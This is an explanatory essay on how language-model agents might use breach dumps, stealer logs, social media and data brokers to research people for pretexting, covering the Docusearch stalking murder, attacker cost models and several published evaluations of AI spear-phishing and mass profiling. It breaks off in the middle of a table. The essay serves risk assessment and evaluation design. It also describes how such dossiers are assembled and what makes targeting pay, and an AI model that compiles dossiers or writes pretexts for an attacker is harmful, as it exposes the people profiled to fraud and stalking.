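# How language model agents could use leaked personal data for pretexting, and what would prevent it

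## Pretexting and the personal data it relies on

Pretexting is getting information, money or access from someone by using a false identity or an invented story. The story, or pretext, gives the target a reason to comply. A pretexter may write, phone or turn up in person. The story usually includes true details about the target, because people who hear their own account number or their manager's name tend to believe the rest. Private investigators did this by phone long before chatbots existed. Pretexting now concerns people who assess AI because a language model that can search and read on its own might do the background research it depends on.

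The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described a typical case in a leaflet for the public, *Pretexting* (2006). A caller who claims to work for a survey firm asks the victim some questions. The caller then uses the answers to impersonate the victim in a call to the victim's bank, claiming to have forgotten a chequebook and to need some account details. On the FTC's account, pretexting requires a lie, so looking up facts in public records, such as who owns a house, does not count.

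### Phishing, spear phishing and identity theft

All of this is social engineering, the general term for deceiving people into giving up secrets, access or money. Phishing is the best-known form. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its *Glossary* of digital identity terms as luring someone, usually by email, to a counterfeit of a service they trust, so that they reveal information the attacker can use to pose as them. Generic phishing sends the same message to many people. IBM's *What is spear phishing?* calls it "a numbers game", since the sender needs only a few recipients to fall for it. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, which requires research first.

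Pretexting overlaps with spear phishing, since a spear-phishing email nearly always contains a pretext. But phishing is a kind of message, whereas pretexting is the use of a story, which may unfold over a long phone call with no link or attachment. Identity theft is a separate category. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Identity Theft* page applies the term to crimes in which someone wrongfully obtains and uses another person's data through fraud or deception, typically for money. A thief can use pretexting to get the data or to exploit it, as in the call to the bank.

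Statistics on pretexting depend on how it is defined. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecoms company Verizon covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and uses "pretexting" only for attacks that build trust through invented scenarios, often by voice. By that definition, pretexting figured in 6% of breaches and phishing in 16%. Verizon also found that pretexting was becoming more common as a way into ransomware and extortion attacks. But TechTarget, a trade publication, noted that the 6% share was the same as the previous year's and that Verizon had only just separated pretexting from credential misuse, so the overall figure is not evidence of growth. The 6% figure probably also understates the role of pretexts, since a well-researched email with a false story would presumably count as phishing.

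### Why a few true details are enough

A true detail works as evidence. Someone who hears a caller mention last week's delivery wonders, perhaps without noticing it, how a stranger could know about that. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{caller knows the detail} \mid \text{caller is genuine})}{P(\text{caller knows the detail} \mid \text{caller is an impostor})}$$

In a hypothetical case, 95 in 100 genuine customers can give their former address, but only 1 in 100 impostors can. A genuine customer is then 95 times as likely as an impostor to answer correctly, so a correct answer is a good reason to trust the caller. If a leak lets 80 in 100 impostors give the address, that ratio drops to about 1.2, and a correct answer is almost no evidence that the caller is genuine. The call sounds exactly as it did before, though, and the person who answers the phone still judges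 callers by the old ratio.

Many organisations use knowledge-based authentication, which checks identity by asking for facts such as a birth date or former address (NIST calls it knowledge-based verification). A bank, phone company or IT help desk that relies on this method treats knowing a fact as proof of identity. The proof is weak because the same facts give access to accounts at many institutions, and nobody can change a birth date after it leaks. By 2006, the FTC was telling consumers not to protect their accounts with a mother's maiden name, a birth date or the last four digits of a Social Security number, because such information was easily available.

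Personal details can also arouse suspicion. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US to judge phishing emails that a language model had written about their own jobs. The participants knew the emails were phishing. Emails that mentioned only the workplace scored 56.6 out of 100 for convincingness, and participants chose to open the link in 31.9% of responses. When the model was also given the recipient's name, job title and duties, plus a coworker and a shared project, the figures rose to 64.3 and 43.0%. These were survey answers, so they don't show how people would act on real email. A third of the comments about personal details (109 of 329) were negative, often because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant, who had never used lesson plans, became suspicious of a request to bring them. A pretexter with bad data may therefore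 do worse than one with very little.

### Four kinds of source

Two of the four main sources are leaked data, meaning personal data that left its holder without permission. Anyone can browse or buy the other two, and investigators who use only such material call their work open-source intelligence.

A breach dump is a copy of records that someone stole from an organisation and passed on or published. Its contents depend on what the organisation kept. A shop's dump might contain names, email addresses, delivery addresses, phone numbers and scrambled passwords, while an insurer's might contain birth dates, national identity numbers and medical claims. The records are not updated after the theft, so addresses and employers become outdated within a few years, though birth dates remain useful. Sellers also relabel old dumps as new, merge several into one and sometimes add invented entries, so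 finding a record in a dump does not prove that it is genuine. Stealing the records is a crime almost everywhere. Whether it is legal to download a copy depends on the country and the purpose, but using one to defraud people is illegal however the user got it.

A stealer log comes from a single device. Malware gathers the saved passwords, browsing data and system details into a file, often along with the cookies that keep the user logged in. The log covers far fewer people than a breach dump but reveals much more about each one, because a list of someone's accounts shows where they bank, shop and see a doctor. Passwords and login sessions become useless once the owner changes or ends them, but the list of accounts goes out of date more slowly. Mistakes are usually about whose data it is, since a shared family computer produces one log that mixes several people's information. Legally, these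 files resemble breach dumps, but they may also contain working passwords, and trading in those to commit fraud is a separate crime in the US and many other countries.

People use social media to post about their own and each other's jobs, colleagues, relatives and travel, and to share photographs. This information can be less than an hour old, but it can also mislead. People inflate their job titles, make jokes and abandon profiles, impostors create accounts, and many people share a name. Reading public posts is generally lawful, but using a program to collect them in bulk usually breaks the platform's terms of use. European data protection law still applies to personal data that people have made public about themselves.

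People-search sites make it easy to find a person's addresses, relatives and phone numbers from a name. They are the public-facing sites of data brokers, companies that collect and sell data on people with whom they have no direct relationship. Brokers get their data from public records, marketing lists and other brokers. Their typical mistakes are merging two people with the same name, presenting an old address as the current one and listing a former flatmate as family. The trade is broadly legal in the US, though the law limits certain uses, such as hiring and lending.

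These sources have different weaknesses. A breach dump may tie a name to a birth date and an address from five years ago, while a public profile may show last month's new job but no identifying number. Someone who can tell that both belong to the same person has an up-to-date record with a fixed identifier, and has also checked each source against the other.

### Aggregation and practical obscurity

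A dossier, meaning a compiled file on one person, can be sensitive even when no single item in it is. The name of a gym, the hour of a weekly class and a photograph of a parked car are each trivial, but together they give a stranger the time and place to find someone. NIST allows for this by defining personal information to include data that can distinguish or trace a person "either alone or when combined with other information".

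Such fragments have mostly stayed separate because combining them takes effort. The protection this gives scattered information is called practical obscurity, and US law has recognised it since 1989. According to FIRE's summary of *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, a CBS news correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for any "matters of public record" in one man's "rap sheet", the bureau's compiled history of a person's arrests, charges and convictions. The correspondent could have found arrest information at local courthouses, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case points out, but the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold the compilation. The effort of going from courthouse to courthouse protected the man's privacy in a way that a single central file would not.

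*The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) cites empirical research showing that obscurity may well be the main protection people rely on for privacy online. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2013) places most of what people post on the social web somewhere between completely hidden and totally obvious. *On the Right to Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2026) describes obscurity as the protection that arises when information is difficult for some people to obtain or correctly interpret. The difficulty of interpretation matters here because an outsider who finds a post may still not know whom or what it refers to.

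A language model agent is a language model that plans and takes steps with tools such as web search, a browser or code. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, then ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next one. This repeats until the model judges the goal met or runs out of budget. Investigation works in much the same way, since each fact suggests where to look next, and the model can also interpret what it reads. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists two misuses of these abilities, which are inferring sensitive attributes from people's public posts and running personalised social engineering on a large scale. If agents make it easier to assemble scattered personal data, practical obscurity shrinks even though no new data has leaked.

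### Remsburg v. Docusearch

Pretexting did serious harm when people still did all the work by hand. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's opinion in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003) describes how a New Hampshire man paid Docusearch, an online information broker, $20 for a woman's birth date in July 1999. Docusearch first sent him birth dates for several women with her name, none of them hers, and he supplied her home address to improve the results. He then paid $45 for her Social Security number, which the broker took from the top of a credit report. He ordered her place of work for $109. That search failed and Docusearch refunded the money, but he had already ordered it again. He paid another $30 for her home address, which he had given the broker weeks before.

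The second search for her workplace succeeded because a subcontractor telephoned her, lied about who was calling and why, and got her to reveal where she worked. Docusearch passed the address to the man, who drove there five weeks later, shot her dead as she left work and killed himself. He had spent $204 over 41 days, after the refund. He also kept a website that referred to stalking and killing her. Docusearch did not know about it, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted in its 2002 order that the record did not show whether a search engine would have found it.

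The woman's mother sued in federal court, which asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court to settle several points of law. The state court held that a broker owes a duty of reasonable care to the person whose information it sells, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results, especially when the broker knows neither the client nor the client's purpose. It also held that people may reasonably expect a Social Security number to stay private, but not a work address, since anyone can watch a person walk into the office. A broker who obtained a work address by a pretext call and sold it might still be liable under the state's consumer protection law. The court did not decide whether Docusearch was liable.

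The ruling on the work address fits poorly with the 1989 decision. Any passer-by could see the address, but combined with her name and home address, which the man already had, it told him where to wait for her. The duty of care better reflects the danger because it depends on what a sale makes possible, not on whether each item is secret.

Many firms were in the same business as Docusearch. In an operation against pretexting, FTC staff reviewed more than 1,000 websites and 500 print advertisements and identified about 200 firms that offered to obtain and sell people's bank or asset information. These offers do not prove that the firms lied to get the data, but banks do not normally give such information to strangers who ask honestly.

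### From data to access

Together, the Docusearch orders and the FTC's two phone calls include four stages, each of which an agent might carry out and a defender might block.

1. Collect: gather facts about a named person. Two measures apply here, precision (the share of an agent's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). The list of wrong birth dates was a failure of precision.
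2. Link: establish which records and accounts belong to the same person. Docusearch's client did this when he supplied a home address to separate one woman from her namesakes. Linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real identity is deanonymization.
3. Convince: use the facts in a story that the target believes. Email studies often report the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. A phone call like the subcontractor's has no such convenient measure.
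4. Pass the identity check: satisfy a bank, phone company or help desk that the caller is someone else. Docusearch's client never needed this stage, whereas the caller with the forgotten chequebook depends on it entirely.

The benchmark for an agent at every stage is the subcontractor with a telephone. An agent adds to the danger only by its uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the agent than with the best alternative.

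## What a test has to measure, and what security evaluations measure now

Uplift is the difference between two results, so anyone who claims that agents help pretexters has to say what they measured and what they compared it with. "Agents can do this" also combines at least five claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, an agent might find forty facts about a John Smith without noticing that they belong to three different men.

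| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds personal data | Precision and recall on a list of facts that the testers already know, plus time and cost per person | A person with a search engine and a people-search site; a skilled investigator |
| It attributes the data to the right person | Share of its matches that are correct, for a stated number of candidates | Simple matching on name and town; a skilled investigator |
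| It gets something out of leaked data | Extra correct facts, or extra successes, when the agent has the leak | The same agent without the leak; a person running a text search on the file |
| It writes a convincing pretext | What people do when they don't know about the test, such as the click rate or the share who give information to a caller | A generic message; a human writer's tailored message |
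| It causes a loss | Money taken or accounts opened per attempt | The same fraud by older methods |

The choice of baseline can determine the result. An agent that returns 80% of the facts on the testers' list adds little if a people-search site returns 75% of them for a few dollars. For messages, testers can compare the agent's writing with a generic email to measure the effect of tailoring, but they need a comparison with a human writer to measure what the agent adds.

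Attribution scores depend heavily on how many people the agent has to choose from. Suppose an agent wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 candidates who are not the target. It will rarely make a false match among 100 candidates, but it will make about ten among 10,000. At most one match can be correct, so any given match in the larger pool is probably wrong. A good score on a small pool is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would do in a search across a whole country.

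Tests that use leaked data need their own baseline because a breach dump is often already a table, so anyone with the file can search for a name and find the birth date. If agents have an advantage here, it is probably in reconciling records that disagree. A test that only requires retrieving one row from one file would not measure that advantage, because a text search can do the same thing.

Testing each claim separately can also obscure how they combine. Suppose that an agent builds a file on the right person 80% of the time, that 10% of the people it then approaches believe the story, and that the bank accepts the resulting answers in 20% of those cases. The attempt then succeeds 1.6% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2). Perfect research would raise that only to 2%, whereas it would fall to 0.8% if the bank accepted the answers half as often. The rates can be multiplied only if each is measured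 on attempts that passed the previous stage. A persuasion test that starts from flawless profiles does not give the right rate for an agent whose own profiles contain errors.

### When research on one person pays

Success rates don't settle whether a criminal would bother. Let *C* be the cost of researching one target, *p* the probability that the attack succeeds and *V* the amount the attacker gains if it does. The expected profit is *pV* − *C*, which is positive only when

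$$V > \frac{C}{p}$$

The lowest payout worth pursuing is therefore the cost per target divided by the probability of success. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker researches a hundred people for every one who pays, so that person's payment must cover the cost of a hundred dossiers.

A test of dossier-building gives two research costs per person, $284 and $16. Assuming 1% of attempts succeed, each success must bring in an average of $28,400 to cover the higher cost, or $1,600 to cover the lower. Few people keep $28,400 where a caller could quickly get at it, but a great many keep $1,600 there.

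The 1% success rate is an assumption, and cheaper research might be worse. The $16 method still has the lower threshold as long as its success rate stays above about 0.056%, roughly an eighteenth of the assumed rate. For very valuable targets, better research can be worth the extra money. If an attacker stands to gain $1 million, the extra $268 is worth paying even if it raises the chance of success by only 0.03 percentage points. So cheap agents would matter most for people of ordinary means, because executives and the wealthy were already worth paying an investigator to research.

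An attacker can also skip the research and send everyone the same message. If that message succeeds 0.2% of the time, research adds only 0.8 percentage points to the success rate, and the thresholds rise to $35,500 and $2,000.

The simple formula leaves out three costs. Someone or something has to contact the target and keep the conversation going. Stolen money has to pass through accounts that don't lead back to the thief, and the people who supply those accounts take a share. The attacker also risks arrest. Let *K* be the cost of contact per target, *f* the fraction of the proceeds that goes on cashing out, and *R* the expected cost of arrest per attempt (its probability times what the attacker would lose). The condition becomes

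$$V > \frac{C + K + R}{p(1 - f)}$$

Suppose contact costs $40, cashing out takes half the money and the attacker ignores the risk of arrest. The threshold is then $64,800 without the agent and $11,200 with an agent that only does research. That is a reduction by a factor of less than six, compared with nearly eighteen in the simple version. Even free research would leave the threshold at $8,000. These extra figures are invented, but they show why safeguards at the bank can protect people whose data is already easy to find. An agent that also made the calls would reduce the contact cost, *K*, and a test of research alone would not measure that reduction.

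### Herley on targeted attacks

This kind of reasoning predates language models. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used it in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) to explain why so few of the two billion people then online were harmed each year, although many neglected basic precautions. Herley separated scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each person. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported on a talk about the paper, in which Herley said that the rewards of a scalable attack grow in proportion to the number of people attacked while the costs grow more slowly, so "you attack everyone as often as possible."

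A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than a mass attacker, so he must choose targets worth more than average to compensate. That works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can identify them. Wealth and fame are concentrated enough. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, which looks too low, but the argument holds as long as they are a minority. Identifying them is harder, since an attacker often has little idea what a given target is worth. Herley concluded that most users never experience most attacks.

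*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft paper, applies the argument to personal details. It says that finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth, even though a dog's name might occasionally open a bank account because people use pets' names as security answers. This cost is a form of practical obscurity. A million dossiers would cost $284 million at $284 each, or $16 million at $16 each.

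Attackers spend much of their money on people who would never have believed the story. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats these people as the attacker's false positives and shows that, as potential victims become rarer, the fraction of them that an attacker can profitably pursue drops dramatically. If one person in 1,000 would believe a story and the attacker can't tell which one, research at $16 per person costs $16,000 per victim. A quick screening that raised the rate to one in 100 would cut this to $1,600, plus the cost of the screening. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) concludes that attackers need either costs that scale or an efficient way to find viable targets in a large population.

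Agents might help with both, by making research cheap and by picking out the people worth approaching. But an attack that requires $16 of research per person is still targeted in Herley's sense, because the thousandth dossier costs as much as the first. His theory therefore predicts that attackers would target less wealthy people than they do now, but not everyone.

It also assumes that attackers want a profit. The man who hired Docusearch spent $204 to find one woman, and the prospect of a poor financial return would not have stopped him. Stalkers and intelligence services are limited by what they are willing to spend, so any drop in the price of research lets them do more.

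### Meta's simulated victims

In July 2024 Meta released a set of security tests alongside its Llama 3 models, including one for spear phishing. In this test, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a language model invented victims, each with an occupation, interests, a location and a cultural background. One model then played the victim while the model under test chatted with it, trying to build rapport and get it to install malware or reveal company secrets. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 without refusal training so that the scores would measure ability without being lowered by refusals.

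Another model judged 250 conversations for each system. Four people also rated ten of each system's conversations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing which system was which. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, the largest Llama 3 model (405B) 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge model's (0.89), though the sample was small.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on these models, also gives success rates. The judge counted 24% of attempts by the 70B model as successful, compared with 14% by the larger 405B model. The victim and the judge were both Llama 3 70B, so the 70B model was tested against one copy of itself and scored by another, which may be why it did better than the larger model. Neither figure estimates how many people would fall for the messages, and Wan and colleagues warn that simulated victims may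 not behave like real ones.

The test covers only the convincing stage. Its personal data was fictional rather than leaked, so the attacking model never had to search for anyone or rule out a namesake. The test also had no generic message or human con artist for comparison. Wan and colleagues compared models with each other and concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose more risk than systems already available to the public. That could be true even if all of those systems helped attackers a great deal.

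Wan and colleagues did measure uplift for hacking in the same paper. They compared novices and experts who attempted hacking exercises using Llama 3 405B with people who had a search engine. The model did not raise completion rates by a statistically significant amount, but results varied so much between participants that the study could only have detected a large effect. A spear-phishing study with the same design would give everyone the same target and the same amount of time, with some using an agent and others using ordinary search.

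### Google DeepMind's cost framework

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the cost threshold. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to demand time or expertise, including sophisticated social engineering. They propose to track costs across a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods. For each stage that slows attackers down, a test would record how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. It would compare these results with those of people or tools that don't use AI.

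To choose seven types of attack, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. One of the seven is phishing. Two activities in the attempts also bear directly on pretexting. Attackers had used AI to study a public database of a target organisation's personnel, and to write more persuasive messages for business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

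The tests were much narrower than the plan. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. They let an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash run up to 30 commands on each challenge, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 11.11% on information gathering and reconnaissance, and 6.25% on exploiting software flaws.

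The 11.11% is for a group of skills in which Rodriguez and colleagues include open-source intelligence, but the reconnaissance techniques they list mostly involve computers, such as scanning machines, mapping a network and finding its credentials. A model could fail at all of these and still be good at finding someone's employer. No challenge required writing a message to persuade someone, and the paper does not mention any personal records or leaked data in the tests. The model tested is also long out of date. The published results are mainly solve rates, with a chart of where AI might reduce costs, so they don't give a dollar figure for *C*.

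### What the 2026 system cards cover

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards at release. By September 2026, the hacking tests in system cards had become far harder, but they were still about software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. It is the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor solved 34. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet,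 which is sensible for hacking tests but meant that the model could not research real people.

OpenAI's choice of scenarios helps to explain the gap. For misuse of Astra's hacking abilities, it plans around a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. A $1,600 fraud is far smaller, even though an agent might be able to repeat it thousands of times. OpenAI does include fraud in its tests of whether the model behaves safely when it can take actions, and reports that Astra handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor. This result is evidence of how willing the model is to commit fraud, but not of how well it would do it.

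Anthropic's tests divide in much the same way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports four hacking tests, all on finding or exploiting software flaws. In one, Mythos 5.1 produced a full working attack on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. The material most relevant to pretexting is in the chapters on harmful requests and on agents.

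In one set of tests, a simulated user steers a long conversation towards harm, on topics that include "tracking and surveillance". Anthropic had already revised that set for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with "evolving threat vectors and adversarial behaviors". Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than Mythos 5 when run without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app. A separate set on influence operations includes requests to profile dissidents and activists, which is research on named people for a hostile purpose. The score in both sets is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately, so an accurate dossier and a useless one would both count as failures.

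Another test gives the model control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks, which include surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the tasks, the same as Mythos 5, while Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75%. These rates cover all the tasks together, so they don't measure how often the models refuse surveillance in particular. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. A model that did not refuse a task did not necessarily complete it well.

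The evaluation closest to a test of persuasive ability is a simulated influence campaign, in which the model runs accounts on invented social media platforms for several weeks. A version with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 on discouraging voters and 28.5 on inflaming social divisions. Both scores were in the range Anthropic associates with its higher tier of manipulation risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the model was close to the maximum score and partly because the targets were simulated. Meta's test from two years earlier also used simulated victims, and testing a far more capable model has not made them more representative of real people.

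*An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, comes closer to the subject. It sets out a way to measure how much text-based models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The institute notes reports that criminals have used language models to profile victims, write phishing campaigns and get remote jobs under false identities. It explains that such reports are a poor measure of how useful the models were, because fraudsters hide what they do and the reports don't always specify which model the criminals used or how well existing defences worked. Measuring help with a whole scenario is the right kind of test for uplift, although a text model's help is not the same as that of an agent that does the searching itself. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which introduces its overview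 of two years of testing, names cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence as major areas, and does not list fraud separately.

Academic researchers have tested other parts of the process. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) compared how well 40 coding agents could copy a real website for use in spear phishing. It counted how many of five expected pages each copy could display and measured how closely those pages resembled the original. Some agents produced all five pages and others produced none. A convincing copy could help an attacker collect a password after the target has clicked a link, so the test is relevant to what a pretext can achieve. It does not show whether an agent could find the target or persuade them to click, and it involves no leaked records.

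### Why real breach dumps stay out of most tests

Claims about leaked data are hard to test openly. University ethics committees normally require consent when researchers use identifiable private information. The people in a leaked dataset haven't consented, and researchers would have to use the stolen contact details to ask them. In the US, federal rules let a committee waive consent only if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk. A study of how much a leaked file could harm the people in it will have trouble meeting that condition.

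European data protection law counts storing or even consulting personal data as processing, so a researcher needs a legal basis before opening a leaked file, and a stronger justification if it contains health records. The law makes some allowances for research but expects safeguards such as replacing names with codes. Password researchers, who have worked with leaked lists for years, can often use such safeguards because they study the passwords and not their owners. A test of whether an agent can find a particular person's records has to keep the details that identify that person. Using a commercial model also means sending the records to another company.

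Volunteers partly solve this problem. They can let researchers look up their leaked records and check the agent's answers, which gives a real measure of precision and recall. But volunteers may be more careful with their data than other people, or more exposed, and they can't consent for relatives and flatmates in the same file. The later stages are even harder to test. Ethics committees sometimes allow researchers to deceive participants if they explain the deception afterwards, but a call to a real bank involves staff and customers who agreed to nothing. No committee would approve taking someone's savings, so evidence on losses, the last row of the table, has to come from actual crimes or from accounts staged with the bank's cooperation.

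Synthetic records avoid most of these problems. Testers can generate a fictional population, write breach dumps and stealer logs about it, and plant outdated addresses, namesakes and invented entries. Because they know every correct answer, they can score the agent exactly. They can run the agent with and without the leak, compare it with a text search of the same files, and publish everything so that others can repeat the test. This would go well beyond Meta's invented profiles, which gave the attacking model details about the victim and so left it nothing to work out. It would also suit the third claim in the table, which is measured by the difference a leak makes.

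Synthetic records can't reproduce the rest of a person's life online. A fictional woman has no former colleagues who post photographs of her, so the agent can't check a leaked address against the real web. Testers can build a small imitation web, but searching it is probably too easy, because a real search returns thousands of irrelevant pages and an imitation contains mostly what its makers thought to include. Testers also have to choose how many errors to put in the records. If they make one address in five out of date, the agent's score partly reflects that choice, and they can't know the right figure for a dump they haven't examined. A model may also recognise the records as fake and refuse more or less often than it would with real ones. Even realistic records can't show whether a real person would believe the caller or whether a real help desk would accept the answers.

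## Testing whether an agent can assemble a dossier on a named person

The most direct test of whether an agent can research a named person used volunteers, who could check what it found about them. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier using only sources anyone can query online. In one study, the agent and professional investigators answered the same questions about seven volunteers. In the other, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs and filled in a survey.

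Antipov (2026) describes the agent in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The agent starts with a name and enough extra information to tell the person from their namesakes. With almost no human help, it then searches social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, forms hypotheses about how the pieces fit together and looks for evidence to test them. It also makes inferences, such as working out someone's time zone from the timestamps on their code. According to a Chinese press account, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), the researchers kept the agent's details private because of the risk of misuse.

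### The comparison with professional investigators

The three investigators charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about the volunteers' families, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. They answered 55% of the questions correctly, spending about four hours per case at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and got 78% when it could spend $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could answer.

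With 88 questions about seven people, a score of 55% means about seven correct answers per person. Each correct answer cost about $41 from an investigator and $2.30 from the agent. Raising the agent's score to 78% cost another $54 per person and added about three correct answers, at nearly $19 each. A pretexter who needs only a few of the easy facts can therefore get them very cheaply and has little reason to pay for the rest.

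Because the investigators could also use AI, the study comes close to measuring uplift over the best alternative, at least for desk research. But Antipov notes that the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. An online-only test therefore excludes methods like the phone call that revealed the woman's workplace in the Docusearch case after a database search had failed. This restriction matters less for mass fraud, since nobody would pay an investigator to make calls about thousands of ordinary people.

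Seven people is a small sample, even with 88 questions, because answers about the same person are correlated. Someone with a rare name and a busy social media account is easier to research on every question. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the investigators' score would be about 10 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same person, the 88 questions would carry as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the margin would be about 19 points. The gap between the agent and the investigators is more reliable than either score, since both faced the same questions about the same people. Three investigators are too few to represent a profession. The volunteers may also be atypical, since people with a lot to hide had a good reason not to sign up.

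### What the volunteers found in their dossiers

The full dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each. At the 1% success rate assumed earlier, an attacker would have to make $10,000 per success to cover that cost, compared with $1,600 for the $16 version.

The 89 volunteers who responded gave their dossiers an average of 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% found at least one fact they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median number of surprising findings was 11. Some dossiers contained evidence of affairs, undisclosed relatives or home addresses. One volunteer was sure their address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have inferred it. Twenty-seven percent of respondents thought the information could do serious harm.

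The volunteers also estimated how long a person would need to produce the same dossier. Their median answer was 30 hours, and another 12% doubted that a human specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours would cost about $2,200, or 22 times as much as the agent. This is weaker evidence than the comparison on the 88 questions, because it relies on guesses by people who had just read a surprising file about themselves.

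About 97% of the volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. These figures are consistent. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing an error, and 12,800 words are enough for many more claims than that.

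An agent with a low error rate can still do damage. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. In one case the agent wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said such an accusation could ruin someone's career. At these rates, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones, and about one of those could cause serious harm.

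If a pretexter gets a detail wrong, the target might notice. If each detail has a 97% chance of being right, a story with five details has an 86% chance of containing no mistakes. The real figure is probably lower, because the 3% average error rate includes easy facts such as a current employer, and the details that make a story convincing tend to be harder to find. The 88 questions were about harder facts, and the agent failed to answer 22% of them correctly even at $70. A pretexter would much rather have a blank than a wrong answer, but the two are scored the same.

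One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by thanking a fictional girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changing a birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altering the dates of an internship. The agent detected that the sources disagreed and wrote in its dossier that the volunteer was engaged in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the fictional girlfriend had any effect, making the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking. A test of one volunteer with a few mild decoys can't show that false trails never work, but it suggests that the agent doesn't simply repeat the first thing it reads.

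### Whether leaked data helped

The agent had access to leaked data. Antipov lists services for searching past leaks among the commercial databases the agent used. These services collect many breach dumps and let customers search them all at once, so searching stolen records takes about as much effort as using a people-search site. Paleka and colleagues could therefore count leaks among the sources that anyone can query.

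Neither press account reports how much these services contributed or how well the agent scored without them. The agent scored 78% with access to both leaked data and the open web, so that figure doesn't measure the value of the leaked data alone.

Leaked data would probably help more with some questions than others. A shop's customer records might supply a home address or show that one person used two email addresses, but they would rarely name a customer's sister or former partner. Leaks could also save money without raising the score, if they helped the agent find facts sooner that it would have found anyway.

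Running the same test without the leak services would measure both effects, but seven people would be too few to detect any but a large one. If leaks supplied five of the 88 answers, blocking them would lower the score by less than six percentage points, and ordinary variation between runs could easily cause a drop of that size.

### What web access adds

An older experiment is more useful for learning which tools an agent needs. In *When LLMs Go Online* (2024, appeared at USENIX Security 2025), Kim, Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all long since superseded. They ran each model without tools, then with a search tool that returned only short extracts from web pages, and finally with the ability to open pages and follow links.

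The first task was to list computer science professors at ten leading universities and collect each one's contact details. Gemini refused. The other two models did well once they could open pages:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Professors correctly named | 570 | 612 |
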